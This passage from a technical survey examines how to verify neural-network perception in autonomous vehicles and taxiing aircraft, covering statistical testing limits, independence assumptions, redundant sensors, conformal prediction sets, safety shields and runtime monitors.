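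The researchers then tried the method in the CARLA simulator with the widely used object detector YOLO11. They drove towards a parked car 500 times at a steady 6 m/s and recorded 181,000 detection results. From these they predicted how often the automatic brakes would prevent a collision starting from a speed of 20 m/s and a distance of 50 m. In 500 test runs from the same start, the car crashed 330 times, which puts the true probability of a crash between 62% and 70% with 95% confidence.

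| Method | Did the predicted range contain the measured one? |
|---|---|
| Intervals widened for differences within cells | Yes, for every cell size |
| Confidence intervals without the widening | Only for small cells |
| Detection rates without confidence intervals | Never |

The test is valuable because the researchers compared the prediction with runs of the whole loop, and because the braking system was unsafe, so the test could show whether the method would wrongly call it safe.

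The proof still assumes that the network's detection rate never varies more within a cell than the fitted curve does. A smooth curve would miss a narrow dip, such as a detector that fails between 22 and 23 m because the obstacle's outline lines up with something behind it. Cleaveland and colleagues report that the assumption largely held in their experiments and leave its theory to future work. The assumption plays the same role as S, the limit on how fast an error can change with position, in the smoothness proofs.

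### Bright and dark taxiways

Even a cell that contains a single position mixes images from different conditions. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) separated the TaxiNet images into bright and dark. The network estimated the heading correctly for 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. Among the dark images in which the aircraft was centred and pointing straight, the network recognised this in 499 but reported that the aircraft was centred and pointing left in 621.

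Watson and colleagues built a separate table of probabilities for each lighting condition. They then calculated the risk that the aircraft would leave the taxiway or turn more than 35 degrees from it within 40 steps. Every calculation assumed at least a 90% chance that the aircraft started centred and straight, and the figures are for the worst distribution of starting positions and headings that meets this condition.

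| Light in steps 1–20 | Light in steps 21–40 | Probability of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 0.030 |
| Bright | Dark | 0.323 |
| Dark | Bright | 0.368 |
| Dark | Dark | 0.551 |
| Pooled | Pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled figure comes from a single table for all the images. It is ten times the actual risk on a bright day and slightly more than half the risk in the dark. An airport that relied on it would have no reason to stop using the system at dusk, though doing so is probably the most useful safety measure available.

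Pooling can also get the average risk wrong, because the pooled model draws the lighting independently for each picture, while in reality a dark picture will almost certainly be followed by another dark one. Suppose a network is wrong 1% of the time in bright light and 50% of the time in the dark, half of all trips take place in the dark, and three errors in a row cause a crash. The pooled error rate is 25.5%, so under the pooled model, the chance that the next three estimates are all wrong is 0.255³, or 1.7%. The real chance is half of 0.5³, or 6.3%, nearly four times as high.

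For TaxiNet, pooling seems to understate the total risk only slightly, and it mainly obscures when the danger occurs. The accuracy figures imply that about 43% of the images were bright. Weighting the all-bright and all-dark results accordingly gives a risk of about 0.33, compared with the pooled 0.307.

Watson and colleagues also prove a bound that holds for any order of bright and dark light. For suitable starting positions, the probability of an error after k stretches of 20 steps is at most 1 − 0.694^k, so the bound for five stretches is 84%. They advise treating the absolute numbers with caution because their model of the aircraft is very simple.

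Both tables still pool wet and dry images, so neither would reveal it if the network also had trouble with wet tarmac.

### What independent samples would require

All these calculations treat images as independent draws from a fixed distribution. Păsăreanu and colleagues state this assumption and call relaxing it challenging but important. The assumption contains three claims, and each can fail while the others hold.

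*The test images must be independent of each other.* The 181,000 results in the braking study came from 500 drives, with 362 results per drive, or about one for every 60 cm of road. Neighbouring images are nearly identical, so the detector will often be right or wrong about a whole run of them. A cell 5 m long contains about 4,300 results. If they were all independent and the detection rate were near 50%, the margin of error for that cell would be about 1.5 percentage points. If all the results from each drive agreed within the cell, there would effectively be only 500 observations, and the margin would be 4.4 points. One remedy is to count drives instead of images, which avoids overstating the precision but makes the sample much smaller.

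*Errors during operation must be independent from frame to frame, given the state*, because the Markov models draw each estimate afresh. The lighting example shows how this assumption can understate the risk. A dirty lens or an unusual vehicle would have the same effect, since neither changes from one frame to the next. Adding the condition to the state solves the problem, as Watson and colleagues did for light, but only for conditions that somebody has listed and can label in the data.

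*The conditions of use must match those in the data.* Suppose Boeing had collected TaxiNet's images only on bright days. The method would have given a risk of about 0.03, which would have been correct for bright days, but the risk in the dark would have been 18 times higher. A million more bright images would have narrowed the interval around 0.03 and made the mistake harder to suspect. For this reason, Mitra and colleagues stress that the dataset has to reflect the conditions in which the system will operate.

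Distribution shift is therefore a different problem from a small sample. A confidence interval measures how much an estimate might vary between samples from the same source, but it doesn't account for a change of source. The test by Peper and colleagues helps because it uses data from the new environment, but someone has to collect those data before the system can rely on them, and again whenever conditions change.

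### The arithmetic of rare errors

Suppose now that every assumption holds and the network makes no errors at all in testing. If its true error rate is p, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, we set this equal to 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

A perfect score on 11,108 images would show that the error rate is below about 0.027%. But a vehicle processes many images, and over 20 frames the chance of at least one error could still be 0.54%. At 20 frames a second, the test could not rule out an average of 19 errors an hour. TaxiNet actually got the heading wrong in 3,333 of the images.

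Many errors are harmless, as the work on contracts showed, so testers might prefer to count only failures of the whole system. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) proves a whole-system guarantee for an agent with a component that blocks actions it cannot show to be safe. The bound has the form r^H, where r is a per-step probability and H is the number of steps. If r is 0.999, the bound falls to 37% after 1,000 steps, which take under two minutes at ten steps a second. To keep the bound at 99% for one hour at that rate, r would have to be about 0.9999997.

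Engineers faced this difficulty long before they used neural networks. Life-critical systems such as flight controls have traditionally had to keep the probability of failure between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours. To show with 95% confidence, by testing alone, that a system fails less than once in 10⁹ hours, testers would need about 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years, without a failure. A million cars driving day and night would take 125 days, and nobody could change the software during that time. The cars would also have to drive in the same mix of roads and weather as the cars that will rely on the result.

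Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined the possible ways around this. They asked how long testers would wait, on average, to see one failure in a system whose probability of failing during a ten-hour mission is 10⁻⁹.

| Copies under test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
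| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They also looked at models that predict a program's reliability from its record of repaired bugs. In one experiment, the failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to 0.08% after six repairs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Developers hope to make learned perception reliable in a similar way, by finding errors, adding images and retraining. This lowers the error rate, but the rarer the remaining errors are, the longer it takes to find the next one.

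Faster testing helps only systems that receive inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a program received one input a month and testers could check ten a second, they could demonstrate the required reliability in 16 days. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that rate would save no time. Testers also have to determine whether each answer is right, which may take longer than producing it. For perception, they need a label for every image. A simulator supplies labels immediately, but only for simulated images.

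Littlewood and Strigini described the same limit in 1993, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes. According to that paper, the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability by testing. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concludes that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically.

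A Bayesian calculation gives a sense of how modest. Suppose that before testing we consider every failure rate λ equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is

∫ e^(−2λt) dλ / ∫ e^(−λt) dλ = (1/2t) / (1/t) = 1/2.

On this assumption, a car that has driven for 10,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of driving another 10,000 without one. A much stronger claim needs evidence from outside the test record, such as knowledge of how the system works.

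### Multiplying independent channels

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, recommend that at least two independent subsystems be able to detect any object. If the subsystems fail independently, the probability that both fail is the product of their separate failure probabilities, so developers can test each one against a much weaker target, which requires far less data.

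For two channels to have a combined failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a given hour, each can have a failure probability of about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Testing one channel to that level takes about 95,000 hours without a failure, or 40 days for a hundred cars, instead of 3 billion hours.

The calculation depends heavily on the two channels failing independently. Suppose that 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other, such as heavy spray from a lorry. The probability that both fail in the same hour is at least 0.01 × 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, or 3.2 × 10⁻⁷, which is more than 300 times the target. To meet the target with this 1% overlap, each channel would have to fail no more than once in 10 million hours, and confirming that rate by testing would take 30 million hours.

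Even that assumes that testers know what share of failures are common to both channels. With the original two channels, the share would have to be below about 1 in 32,000. To establish this by observation, testers would need to see some 95,000 failures of one channel, none of which also affected the other. At one failure every 32,000 hours, this would take 3 billion hours. Proving independence this way therefore requires the same testing that redundancy was supposed to avoid.

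Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about programs that separate teams write to the same specification. They argue that no feasible experiment can establish that such programs fail independently at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify treating it as an axiom. Experiments with several versions of a program also gave them reason to doubt it.

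Neural networks seem to have the same problem. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) reports that networks trained for the same task make correlated errors. The researchers retrained groups of up to five networks with an objective designed to make their errors more independent, but the groups still performed far worse than independent networks would have. This isn't surprising, since an image that is hard for one network, such as one of a person half hidden behind a van, is likely to be hard for the others.

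Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues have a stronger case than this experiment suggests, because they propose different kinds of sensor. Darkness can blind a camera but does not affect radar, and understanding the physics behind this is a better reason to expect the sensors to fail independently than any feasible number of test drives. Redundancy can also make a car much safer even if nobody can demonstrate by how much.

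However, if either channel can trigger the brakes, the car brakes for the false alarms of both. Two channels that each give one false alarm every ten hours will together give about one every five hours. If designers respond by requiring both channels to agree before braking, they lose the protection, because a failure in either one is then enough to miss a pedestrian.

Channels that rely on different physics can also fail together if both use labels from annotators who followed the same rule, or if both pass their results to the same planner. In Tempe, another sensor that classified the pedestrian as "other" would not have helped, because Uber's planner treated such objects as motionless.

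## Sets of possible symbols and checks during operation

When an interval analyser cannot determine whether a variable is 5 or 10, it returns an interval that contains both. TaxiNet returns one position and one heading for every image, however unclear. If a network could instead output a set of symbols, such as "pedestrian or cyclist", the rest of the system could look for an action that is safe for both. This only helps if the set contains the true symbol, and a simple statistical method can ensure that it usually does.

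### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* makes a classifier output a set of labels instead of a single label. The probability that the set contains the true label is its *coverage*. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes a four-step version, which could run as follows for 99% coverage.

1. Choose a score that measures how badly a label fits an image. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) gives a simple one, which is 1 minus the probability that the network assigns to the label.
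2. Take a *calibration set* of, say, 999 labelled images that played no part in training, and compute the score of each image's true label.
3. Sort the scores and use the 990th smallest as the cutoff. In general, for n images and a permitted miss rate α, the cutoff is the score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For each new image, output every label whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

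Suppose the cutoff is 0.8, and the network gives a new image probabilities of 0.70 for "pedestrian", 0.25 for "cyclist", 0.04 for "vehicle" and 0.01 for "other". The scores are 0.30, 0.75, 0.96 and 0.99, so the predicted set is "pedestrian or cyclist".

If nothing distinguishes the new image from the calibration images, the score of its true label is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 when ranked with the 999 calibration scores. It therefore has a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990. In that case, it is no higher than the cutoff, so the set includes the true label.

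The argument holds for any network, but a bad network gives low probabilities to true labels, which raises the cutoff and makes the sets larger. The images must be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 1,000 labelled images is equally likely. Independent draws from one source meet this condition. Distribution shift removes the guarantee, for example when the calibration images come from dry days and the new image from a wet one.

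If γ maps a set of labels to all the scenes in which at least one of them is true, then coverage is the soundness condition, except that it must hold at least 99% of the time rather than always. Obtaining coverage does not require defining the camera function g.

### What the 99% refers to

*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that the guarantee is an average over both new images and calibration sets. An unlucky calibration set gives a cutoff that is too low. About one in twenty calibration sets of 999 independent images would lead to a miss rate above 1.6%.

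A bigger problem is that coverage is averaged over images. Suppose pedestrians appear in 1% of frames, and the predicted sets never include "pedestrian" but are correct for all the remaining frames. The car then never detects a pedestrian, even though the sets have the promised 99% coverage.

99% coverage for every individual image would be better, but *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that, without assumptions about the distribution of the data, the only way to guarantee this is to output every label every time. Similarly, a sound network that has to work with any possible camera must always output every state, since it can never rule one out.

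A partial remedy is to calibrate each class separately. *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (2024) describes computing each label's cutoff only from calibration images with that label. A 99% guarantee for pedestrians then requires at least 99 images of pedestrians. With fewer, the cutoff falls past the end of the list of calibration scores, so every set has to include "pedestrian". If pedestrians appear in 1% of frames, developers would need about 9,900 frames to collect that many. Even then, the guarantee is an average over pedestrians, so the network could miss all those in dark clothes at night if they are rare enough.

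The guarantee also covers only one image at a time. Over 20 images, the chance of at least one miss could be as high as 20 × 1% = 20%. This bound holds whether or not the misses are independent. To keep the bound at 1% for an hour at 20 frames a second, the miss rate per frame would have to be 1 in 7.2 million. At that rate, the cutoff could not exclude any label until the calibration set contained about 7.2 million images.

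### A shield for a taxiing aircraft

A *shield* is a component that blocks actions not shown to be safe for the states the system may be in. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) built one for a taxiing task like TaxiNet's. Their task has 15 states, one for each combination of five bands across the taxiway and three headings.

They start with a shield for an aircraft whose true state is always known. For each state and action, a model checker calculates the risk that the aircraft will soon leave the taxiway or turn too far, assuming the best possible choices after that action. The shield permits the action if this risk is below a threshold, which they set at 10%, 20% or 30%.

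On board, the network outputs a conformal set of states, and the shield permits an action only if it would permit that action in every state in the set.

| States in the set | Permitted actions |
|---|---|
| Right edge, pointing straight | Straight, left |
| Left edge, pointing straight | Straight, right |
| Either of these two | Straight |
| Right edge pointing right, or left edge pointing left | None |

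In the last row, an aircraft at the right edge has to turn left and one at the left edge has to turn right, so no action is safe for both. Scarbro and colleagues call this being *stuck*. They don't specify what the aircraft should do next, but suggest it could take another picture, stop or alert a person.

If the set contains the true state, every permitted action is acceptable in that state. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) states more generally that coverage carries over to any condition a system enforces across the whole set. We might therefore expect each permitted action to be acceptable at least 99% of the time.

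Scarbro and colleagues aim for a guarantee of this kind but do not prove it, because the shield changes which images the camera receives. Their calibration data represent an aircraft that chooses actions at random, and a shielded aircraft spends different amounts of time in each place. Suppose the sets miss the true state in 0.5% of images near the centre line and 10% near the edge. If 5% of the calibration images come from near the edge, the overall miss rate is about 1%. If the shielded aircraft spends 30% of its time there, the miss rate rises to 3.35%, even with the same network, weather and camera.

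One proposal is to collect new data with the shield running, recalibrate, and repeat. But each recalibration changes the shield and therefore the data, and whether this procedure produces the guarantee is left to later work.

They tested the shield with 5,500 images from a simulated wheeled robot that stood in for the aircraft. The calibration set had 825 images, an average of 55 per state, which is too few to give each state its own 99% guarantee. As they raised the coverage from 95% to 99.5%, the sets grew, and the aircraft failed less often but got stuck more often. At 95% coverage, it completed more runs than an aircraft whose shield trusted the network's single best estimate, but at higher coverage it got stuck so often that it completed fewer.

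Scarbro and colleagues prove that if perception is perfect, the aircraft never gets stuck, and the threshold is λ, then the chance of failure within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)^n. For a 10% threshold and 20 steps, this bound is 88%, so the guarantee would be weak even if the network made no mistakes.

### Using the history of estimates

The conformal shield uses only the current image. If the aircraft was at the right edge a moment ago, it cannot be at the left edge now, but the shield still blocks a left turn if the latest set includes the left edge.

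Scarbro and Ravi Mangal address this in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, models a system whose controller receives only imperfect observations of the true state. The controller keeps a *belief*, a probability for each possible state, and updates it after every action and estimate. The update requires the probability of each estimate in each state. Scarbro and Mangal use Clopper–Pearson intervals for these probabilities, so their shield keeps a range of beliefs instead of one. It permits an action only if the action is safe with probability at least β under every belief in the range.

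They work through an example with two states, A and B, in which the system stays in the same state. At first, the probability of A is between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then gives an estimate that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state A and 0.2 to 0.4 in state B. The lowest possible new probability of A is

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54,

and the highest is 0.87. If an action is safe only in A and β is 0.6, the shield blocks it. If the network gives the same estimate again, the same calculation raises the lower limit to 0.67, and the shield permits the action.

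Like the Markov models of TaxiNet, this calculation assumes that errors in successive images are independent. If a smear on the lens causes the same mistake twice, the shield's confidence in the wrong result will therefore increase.

On the other hand, this shield avoids the conformal shield's problem with calibration data. It uses separate probabilities for each state, so they remain correct when the aircraft spends more time near the edge. They can still become wrong if the weather changes.

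The exact range of beliefs soon becomes too complicated to compute, so Scarbro and Mangal enclose it in a simpler shape with a lower and an upper limit for each state's probability. As in interval analysis, this can cause false alarms, in which the shield blocks safe actions, but it will not permit an action that the exact calculation would block. Each decision took an average of 83 milliseconds on the taxiing task, compared with 9 microseconds for a simpler shield that tracks a single belief. The method was too slow for a task with 344 states.

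With the error rates measured for TaxiNet, the interval shield failed in 25.5% of 20-step runs and got stuck in 21.5%. The single-belief shield failed in 35.5% and got stuck in 15.5%. An older shield by Carr and colleagues records only which states are possible, as a classical γ would, not how probable they are. It got stuck in 91% of runs because TaxiNet confuses so many states that hardly any action is safe in all the possible ones.

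### The two shields compared

Scarbro and Mangal compared their shield with the conformal one on the same taxiing model, using perception data from the earlier robot simulation. In each run, a learned controller proposed an action at every step. If the shield blocked it, the system chose a permitted action at random. If no action was permitted, the run ended as stuck. The researchers drew the network's error rates at random from the intervals. The table shows the conformal shield at its two extreme settings. It shows each of the other shields at the setting with the fewest failures, which also had the most completed runs.

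| Shield | Setting | Failed | Stuck | Completed 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal | 99.5% coverage | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Conformal | 95% coverage | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Interval | β = 0.90 | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Single belief | β = 0.95 | 47% | 15% | 38% |

The paper gives 200 runs for each row, but the margins of error it prints for the interval and single-belief shields correspond to about 100. The difference in failures between the first and third rows is large enough to be convincing with either number of runs. The difference persisted when the researchers searched for error rates that would cause more failures, with the conformal shield failing in 15.5% of runs and the interval shield in 39%.

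The best choice depends on how dangerous it is to get stuck. A taxiing aircraft can usually stop and wait for a pilot, so an operator might reasonably prefer the conformal shield at 99.5%, even though the aircraft would hardly ever finish its journey. A car on a motorway cannot safely stop in its lane, so its designers would have to count many of the stuck runs as dangerous too. None of these shields is close to good enough for real use, since even the safest setting failed in one run out of eight.

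The comparison assumes no distribution shift, so it does not test the exchangeability premise. It shows how much each shield gains from the information it uses, but not which would perform better on a new taxiway.

### Checking a contract without the true state

A perception contract is a relation between true and estimated states that keeps the whole system safe. The vehicle cannot check each estimate against the contract and raise an alarm when it is broken because, as Mitra and colleagues point out, this requires the true state, which the vehicle does not have.

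In the earlier lane example, an estimate of 2 m is harmless if the true offset is 0.5 m and dangerous if it is −0.5 m, and the car cannot distinguish the two cases.

### Monitoring the estimates alone

Păsăreanu and colleagues remove the true states from the contract. They use their model of the aircraft and controller to derive a rule about which *sequences* of estimates are safe, and a monitor can check this rule on board.

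In the version with three bands and three headings, the aircraft starts in the middle band, pointing straight. Suppose the network wrongly reports that the aircraft is pointing right. The controller turns left, which takes the aircraft to the left band, pointing left. Only a right turn is safe from there, so the monitor now accepts only the three of the nine possible estimates that make the controller turn right.

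The monitor needs only seven internal states, one for each combination of band and heading that the modelled aircraft can safely reach. The model is deterministic, so the monitor can work out every later position from the starting position and the commands, in effect by dead reckoning, without observing the true state.

The guarantee therefore assumes that the real aircraft starts where the model does and moves exactly as the model predicts. Wind and tyre slip would make the calculated position drift from the real one, and the aircraft has a camera to correct such drift. A model that included slip would have to allow for several possible true states after each command, which would make the rule stricter. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that in some systems no sequence of estimates would be acceptable.

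The probability that the monitor would raise an alarm, calculated from TaxiNet's measured error rates, approached 1 as runs got longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. On a long enough run, the aircraft will almost certainly need a safe response to an alarm.

### From an estimate to a set of true states

An ordinary perception contract gives the acceptable estimates for each true state. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) uses an *inverse perception contract*, which takes an estimate and returns a set that should contain the true value. This set also gives the range of possible errors.

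The researchers tested the idea on a real drone that had to find and land on a marked pad. A small neural network took in the drone's own state and the pad's estimated position, and output an ellipsoid meant to contain the pad's true position. They trained the network on 5,000 measurements, penalising ellipsoids that missed the true position or were too large. Without the size penalty, the network could have avoided every miss by returning an ellipsoid that covered the whole room.

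The drone landed only if the ellipsoid fitted inside a box 10 cm wide, 10 cm long and 5 cm high. Otherwise it flew to the near edge of the ellipsoid and measured again. It landed safely in all ten trials. With a tiny fixed ellipsoid, which amounts to trusting every estimate, it failed in nine of ten trials.

This is strong evidence that knowing the size of an error helps, but the sets were right only under the training conditions. Most of the error came from a delay between the camera and the system that tracked the drone. Sun and colleagues changed one software setting, increasing the number of images waiting in the camera's buffer from one to five. With the same pad and room, the share of ellipsoids that missed the pad rose from 0.19% to 11.05%.

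Sun and colleagues also prove a bound on the miss rate, but it is probably too loose to be useful here. It assumes independent samples, while theirs came from continuous flights, and it includes the term

12 (L/a) √(p/N),

where p is the number of parameters in the network, N is the number of samples, L limits how fast the result can change with the parameters, and a is a margin used in training. The connections between the two hidden layers alone account for more than 8,000 parameters. With 5,000 samples, the term is therefore more than 15 L/a, and the bound exceeds 100% unless L/a is below about 0.06. They could get a tighter guarantee by using conformal prediction to set the size of the ellipsoids from separate flights, although the flights would still have to be exchangeable with later ones.

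### Acting on the most dangerous state

Miao and colleagues start from the *preimage* of a contract, the set of all true states for which the contract allows a given estimate. In the lane example, this is the γ described earlier, which runs from 0 to 1 m for an estimate of 2 m.

Taken literally, this leaves nothing to correct, because a contract allows an estimate only in states where the controller's response to it is safe. The original response is therefore safe throughout the preimage. A correction is useful only if the set also includes states in which the network's error would be harmful. Miao and colleagues learned their sets from data instead of calculating them from a contract, so the sets can include such states. They collected 5,000 pairs of true and estimated values in three hours of simulated driving and used them to train a network that returns many possible true states for each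 estimate.

The car then acts as if it were in the most dangerous of these states. For example, it behaves as if the car ahead were 18 m away when the distance could be anywhere from 18 to 34 m. Unlike a shield, this method always produces an action. The corrected trips took only 2.8% longer on average than trips with perfect perception.

Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected car stays safe under two main assumptions. First, the learned set must always contain the true state, which it did not in the 12 scenarios that the correction failed to make safe. Second, an action that is safe in one state must also be safe in every less dangerous state. Miao and colleagues chose the weights in their measure of danger by trial and error to meet this second condition.

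The condition is reasonable for the distance to the car ahead, since braking hard enough for 18 m is also hard enough for 34 m. It can fail for steering. Suppose the car in the lane example could be 0.9 m to the left of the centre or 0.8 m to the right. If danger is measured by distance from the centre, the correction assumes that the car is 0.9 m to the left and moves it half that distance, 0.45 m, to the right. If the car was actually on the right, it ends up 1.25 m from the centre, beyond the 1 m limit. Going straight would have been safe in both positions, and a shield that checked both would have permitted it.
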